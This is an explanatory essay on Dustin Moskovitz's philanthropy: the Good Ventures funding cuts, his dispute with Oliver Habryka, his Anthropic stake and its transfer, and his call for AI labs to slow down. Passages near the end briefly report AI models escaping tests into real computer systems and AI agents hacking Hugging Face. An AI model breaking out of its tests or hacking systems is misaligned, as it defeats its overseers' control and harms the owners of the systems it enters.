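Habryka isn't a neutral witness. Lightcone had lost funding, and he believed that the combined grantmaking of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy was "quite bad for the world", a view he expected most readers to reject. He had also worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which were meant to give other donors a way to fund this kind of work, and he said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him and declined to pay for Lightspeed's development. Moskovitz didn't dispute this. He said he was sorry if this had happened and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time and energy.

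### Why an independent regranter wouldn't have solved it

So that one donor would not have to answer for everything, a commenter proposed that Good Ventures endow a regranter with one large, permanent gift. The regranter would be a legally independent organisation that chose its own grants. If it funded something weird, Good Ventures could reply that it had no control over the decision.

Moskovitz had once suggested the same reply himself, but his team told him, "politely and quite correctly", that it was naive to expect critics to accept it. As an example, he wrote that he and Tuna were "known (and largely reviled) locally" for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial former district attorney of San Francisco. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, and he hadn't voted in the recall election either. The only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin.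 The couple published a statement explaining this, but it helped only a little.

The Boudin grant was already several steps removed from what people blamed Moskovitz for, since he hadn't chosen to support Boudin and the money wasn't for that purpose. An endowment would add one more step, but there is little reason to think hostile critics would respect it after ignoring the others. The case is a real example of the problem he was describing, though it may exaggerate the danger, because a local fight over a prosecutor probably attracts more anger than a research grant on shrimp would.

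Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still get the blame under an endowment. He favored one anyway, because it would put more people in charge of where money went, which Moskovitz said he wanted. He didn't think the risk to the couple's reputation was a good altruistic reason to refuse, though he added that it was their money. Moskovitz wanted other donors who would share both the decisions and the blame. He said he might reconsider an endowment in some years "if it truly becomes impossible to achieve real plurality".

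### What reopened, and who else is paying

Good Ventures later reversed part of its withdrawal. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced under Berger's original post that Good Ventures was now open to funding digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures would also consider more right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy (research on the largest questions about humanity's future), case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't think this was a huge change in practice, because it was working more with other donors. The announcement did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationalist community.

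Moskovitz had left the forum by then. In early 2025 he told another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, that he didn't plan to take part any more. Gooen had been asking for a clearer account of the relationship between Open Philanthropy and the EA community. Moskovitz replied that it was "pretty dang hard to have the community be accountable to OP". He said he could withhold money after the fact, but he couldn't have stopped Bankman-Fried from going on podcasts. By late April he had deleted his account, according to the notes to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. Habryka has also stopped posting on the forum and recommends that others do the same.

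There is some evidence that the dependence on Good Ventures has eased. In late 2024 Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and he expected this to continue. Muehlhauser denied this and said that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists interested in catastrophic risks. In 2025 roughly a fifth of the money that Coefficient Giving directed came from other donors. Habryka might not count all of that, since he wanted to exclude money that donors would have given without its advice. New donors also help the fields that lost funding only if they are willing to fund those fields.

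Habryka has gone back to building alternatives. In 2026 he discussed plans for a better version of the S-Process, the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to combine the judgments of several grant evaluators, with Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for EA and AI safety software. By August he had launched a $35-million-a-quarter project to reform grantmaking, which he described to Wolf Tivy in *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership*. That rate equals $140 million a year, nearly five times what Good Ventures can have withdrawn, at most, in 2024. The comparison is loose, because the 2024 exits included animal welfare and Habryka's plans are mainly about AI safety.

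## The Anthropic investment and his call for a slowdown

Moskovitz wanted more say over what his grants paid for. He invested in Anthropic himself, so he didn't need anyone's recommendation to back it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. It named Moskovitz among the other investors but did not give individual amounts. If Tallinn put in the most, as lead investors usually do, Moskovitz put in less than $62 million, and probably much less, since several others also invested.

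Moskovitz isn't on the list of investors that Anthropic published for its next round, which Sam Bankman-Fried led. But Moskovitz did become a board observer, which let him attend board meetings without voting.

In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told The New York Times that they did this to avoid personally profiting from selling the shares on the public market. He declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz still called himself a board observer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on 10 October 2025. By November 2026 the Times was describing the role in the past tense.

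The stake's value is unclear. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* says it had "reportedly" reached roughly $500 million when he moved it. According to the Times, it would have been worth billions by 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

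### From "go slow" to "stop racing"

On the day of the listing, the Times published a statement from Moskovitz, which Jacobine reposted. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said. He thought AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing".

The Times added that he had made similar points in multiple social media posts, which it summarised as a worry that Anthropic, and AI in general, were advancing too quickly for society to control. The summary gave no dates or quotations, so the Stratechery interview from 13 months earlier is a better guide to how his position changed.

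In that interview he already called the technology "really dangerous" and wanted it to develop more slowly, but he presented this as good business. He expected "something pretty bad" to happen, followed by a chilling effect that would hurt both Asana and the AI labs, so he thought companies that took more care now would get further in the end. He also distanced himself from the people in effective altruism who wanted a pause, calling them a particular subgroup and saying "I'm not on that letter".

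Events the following summer gave some reason to doubt that argument. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). A few months later, investors gave Anthropic more money than any company had ever raised in a stock market listing. The incidents did little to discourage investors, though Moskovitz may have had a much worse accident in mind. His 2026 statement doesn't appeal to the companies' own interests.

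By his own account, Moskovitz had been wrong about AI before. When he began investing in Vicarious in 2012, he dismissed effective altruists' worries as science fiction. He imagined that developers would keep powerful AI disconnected from the internet and turn it off if there was a problem. He now calls that idea "so dumb", since connecting AI to the internet was the first thing developers did. Around the time of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, he thought language models would never scale because they couldn't do maths. He later reviewed predictions like this and found that he had been "totally wrong".

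He now puts much of the blame on "Moloch", a name for competitive pressures that push everyone towards a result nobody wants. If he is right, asking one company to restrain itself won't achieve much, because its rivals will carry on. This may be why he addressed all the frontier AI companies.

Anthropic's position seems close to Moskovitz's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for the listing, concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own but that it thought pacing AI development had to happen across the industry. Moskovitz's statement did not address the hard part of the question, which is whether Anthropic should slow down even if nobody else does. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

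Others doubt that a collective slowdown is possible. Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in 2026, days after it confidentially filed to go public, and sceptics told Scientific American that such announcements can look like business strategy. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" because, he said, Elon Musk would never agree to one. In his statement to the Times, Moskovitz did not propose any law, treaty or agreement that might change this.

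Another claim, that Moskovitz tried to get the listing delayed, is based on an aggregator's summary of a post on X, which is not enough to establish it. He told the Times that AI development should slow down, but that is different from asking for a sale of shares to be postponed. If he did ask for a delay, it had no obvious effect. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares were trading 24 days later.

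### The conflict-of-interest charge

Until early 2025, Moskovitz, the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, also owned part of Anthropic. Some of those nonprofits try to influence regulation that could raise or lower Anthropic's value.

Politico brought this to wide attention in October 2023, when Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023), summarising the report, noted that critics feared the fellows would draw attention to long-term risks and away from more immediate rules that would restrict AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organisation funding them has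 specific policy interests.

Stretton's objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on whether the fellows gave bad advice. The couple did own Anthropic shares at the time.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made a different accusation, writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Sacks did not name Moskovitz, but Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, soon widened the attack to an "AI safety industrial complex".

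These critics disagree about how AI companies benefit. Those in Politico thought that Open Philanthropy's network would help the companies escape regulation, while Sacks thought that Anthropic wanted more regulation because startups would suffer most. A company could want both weak rules for its current products and strict rules that keep out new competitors. But the best-known law that Anthropic supported, California's SB 53, demands more transparency from the leading AI labs, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to burden only smaller rivals.

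The shares also can't have been Moskovitz's original reason for funding AI safety, since Open Philanthropy first supported the field in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. Even if the $500 million estimate is right, the stake was worth less in early 2025 than the $579 million that Good Ventures gave away in 2023 alone. Funding a whole research field would have been an expensive way to raise the stake's value. This doesn't answer Stretton, though, because people can have a conflict of interest without acting on it.

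*The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a political campaign group, puts Moskovitz at the centre of a network of donors connected to Anthropic. By the group's count, the donors had paid out $5.9 billion and had pledged but not yet paid another $37.8 billion.

Replies from Moskovitz are harder to find. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) included responses to Sacks from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from the investor Reid Hoffman, but none from Moskovitz. Moskovitz recorded the Stratechery interview four days before Sacks's post, so it can't be a reply either, but in it he answered a related criticism. When the interviewer suggested that his millions were enabling the whole of effective altruism, he said that the movement wasn't one organisation and that he and Tuna gave "particular orgs money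 to do particular things". He accepted that people could legitimately disagree with Open Philanthropy's involvement in restricting chip exports. Of the supposed patchwork of AI regulations, he asked "Can we have one first?" and said that most of what Open Philanthropy had tried had got nowhere.

Berger addressed the Anthropic connection more directly in September 2026, when Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, told him that some people saw his organisation as the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger said. He also said that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves.

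### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky, the couple's closest adviser on AI, also had a conflict of interest. When Moskovitz invested in 2021, Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy and was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Moskovitz had known of her for about a decade, and later thanked her for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for the couple's first meeting with him. The people involved were closely connected, but that doesn't show that Karnofsky recommended the investment.

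Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He said he was no longer much involved in grants, but that people were confused about this because he had once overseen them. He wanted "less ambiguity about my role" in grant decisions, partly because his wife was president of a major AI company. He has also disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

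After his departure, he planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a time. He would no longer be on the staff that investigated grants, but he would still help to oversee the organisation that recommended them.

At Carnegie, he planned to continue his work on early warning signs of dangerous AI. He wanted developers to commit in advance to having protections ready when those signs appeared, and to pause if the protections weren't ready. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic, one of those developers, had hired him. The couple gave away their shares at around the same time, although the reason Levine gave concerned only their own profit.

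### What the transfer changed

The couple were already giving away most of their wealth, so most of any profit from Anthropic would probably have gone to charity anyway. They made sure of this by giving up the shares early. That rebuts the crudest version of the charge, that Moskovitz was funding AI safety to get richer.

Moskovitz could still be biased by wanting more money for good causes, even though that motive is unselfish. If the nonprofit still holds the Anthropic shares, it can give away more whenever their price rises, which gives a donor who cares about those causes a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

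How serious this is depends on who controls the nonprofit. The Washington Examiner wrote that Moskovitz had transferred the stake to "his charity". If the couple run it, they may still decide when to sell the shares, how to vote them and who receives the proceeds, but they may have given up those decisions if it is an independent organisation with its own board. Outsiders can't tell who controls it or check whether any of the money goes to groups that evaluate Anthropic. Naming the nonprofit would help, but Moskovitz may be reluctant to do so for the reason he gave in 2024, that critics use such details against him.

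Grantees could face a conflict of interest. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Smith notes that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. If Redwood one day had to investigate Anthropic while its budget depended on Anthropic's share price, a damning report could reduce its own funding.

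This could happen even if the couple's old shares never fund AI safety work. Anthropic's founders and employees are expected to become major donors, and Coefficient Giving is a favorite among the company's executives. The technology site TNW argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

Moskovitz's own behavior is some evidence against the worry. On the day of the listing, he publicly told Anthropic to slow down, which would probably have hurt its share price if the company had listened. The stake didn't keep him from speaking out. But he is a billionaire who had already given the shares away, and a nonprofit with salaries to pay may find it harder to be so blunt.

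### An observer's influence on the company

If Moskovitz invested to promote safety, he had few formal means of doing so. He could listen, ask questions and try to persuade people at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's earlier grant to OpenAI, which was meant to influence that developer, came with a vote on the board.

Anthropic's founders hold a special Class F share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its public mission. An early investor with a minority stake, like Moskovitz, could not have forced them to change pace. His money also soon stopped mattering much, because the entire 2021 round made up less than 0.1% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by the time it filed for its listing.

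So Moskovitz could promote safety through the investment mainly by helping Anthropic exist and then trusting it to set a good example. The company still defends that theory. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something its rivals compete on.

For this to work, rivals have to copy Anthropic's caution without also speeding up to keep pace with its products. Moskovitz, who was still attending Anthropic's board meetings, gave reasons to doubt that in the Stratechery interview. He didn't think any lab had much of a technical lead that others couldn't copy, and he observed that they were all using Anthropic's models to write code, "which is really crazy". That meant Anthropic was selling its competitors a tool that helped them catch up. He also worried that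 even direct safety research, such as work on understanding what happens inside AI models, could help people build more dangerous ones. He called this a "super real tension" and said he didn't feel "super resolved" about it.

Some safety researchers already considered Anthropic dangerous by the time of the listing. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026, writing that it and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". On the day the shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The protesters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

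Adler was describing only people he knows, and Anthropic still employs many people who joined because they were worried about AI. But Coxon had seen the company from the inside, and his complaint about racing is close to the one Moskovitz made two months later. Moskovitz did not go as far as Adler. He named Anthropic first but asked every other frontier company to slow down as well.
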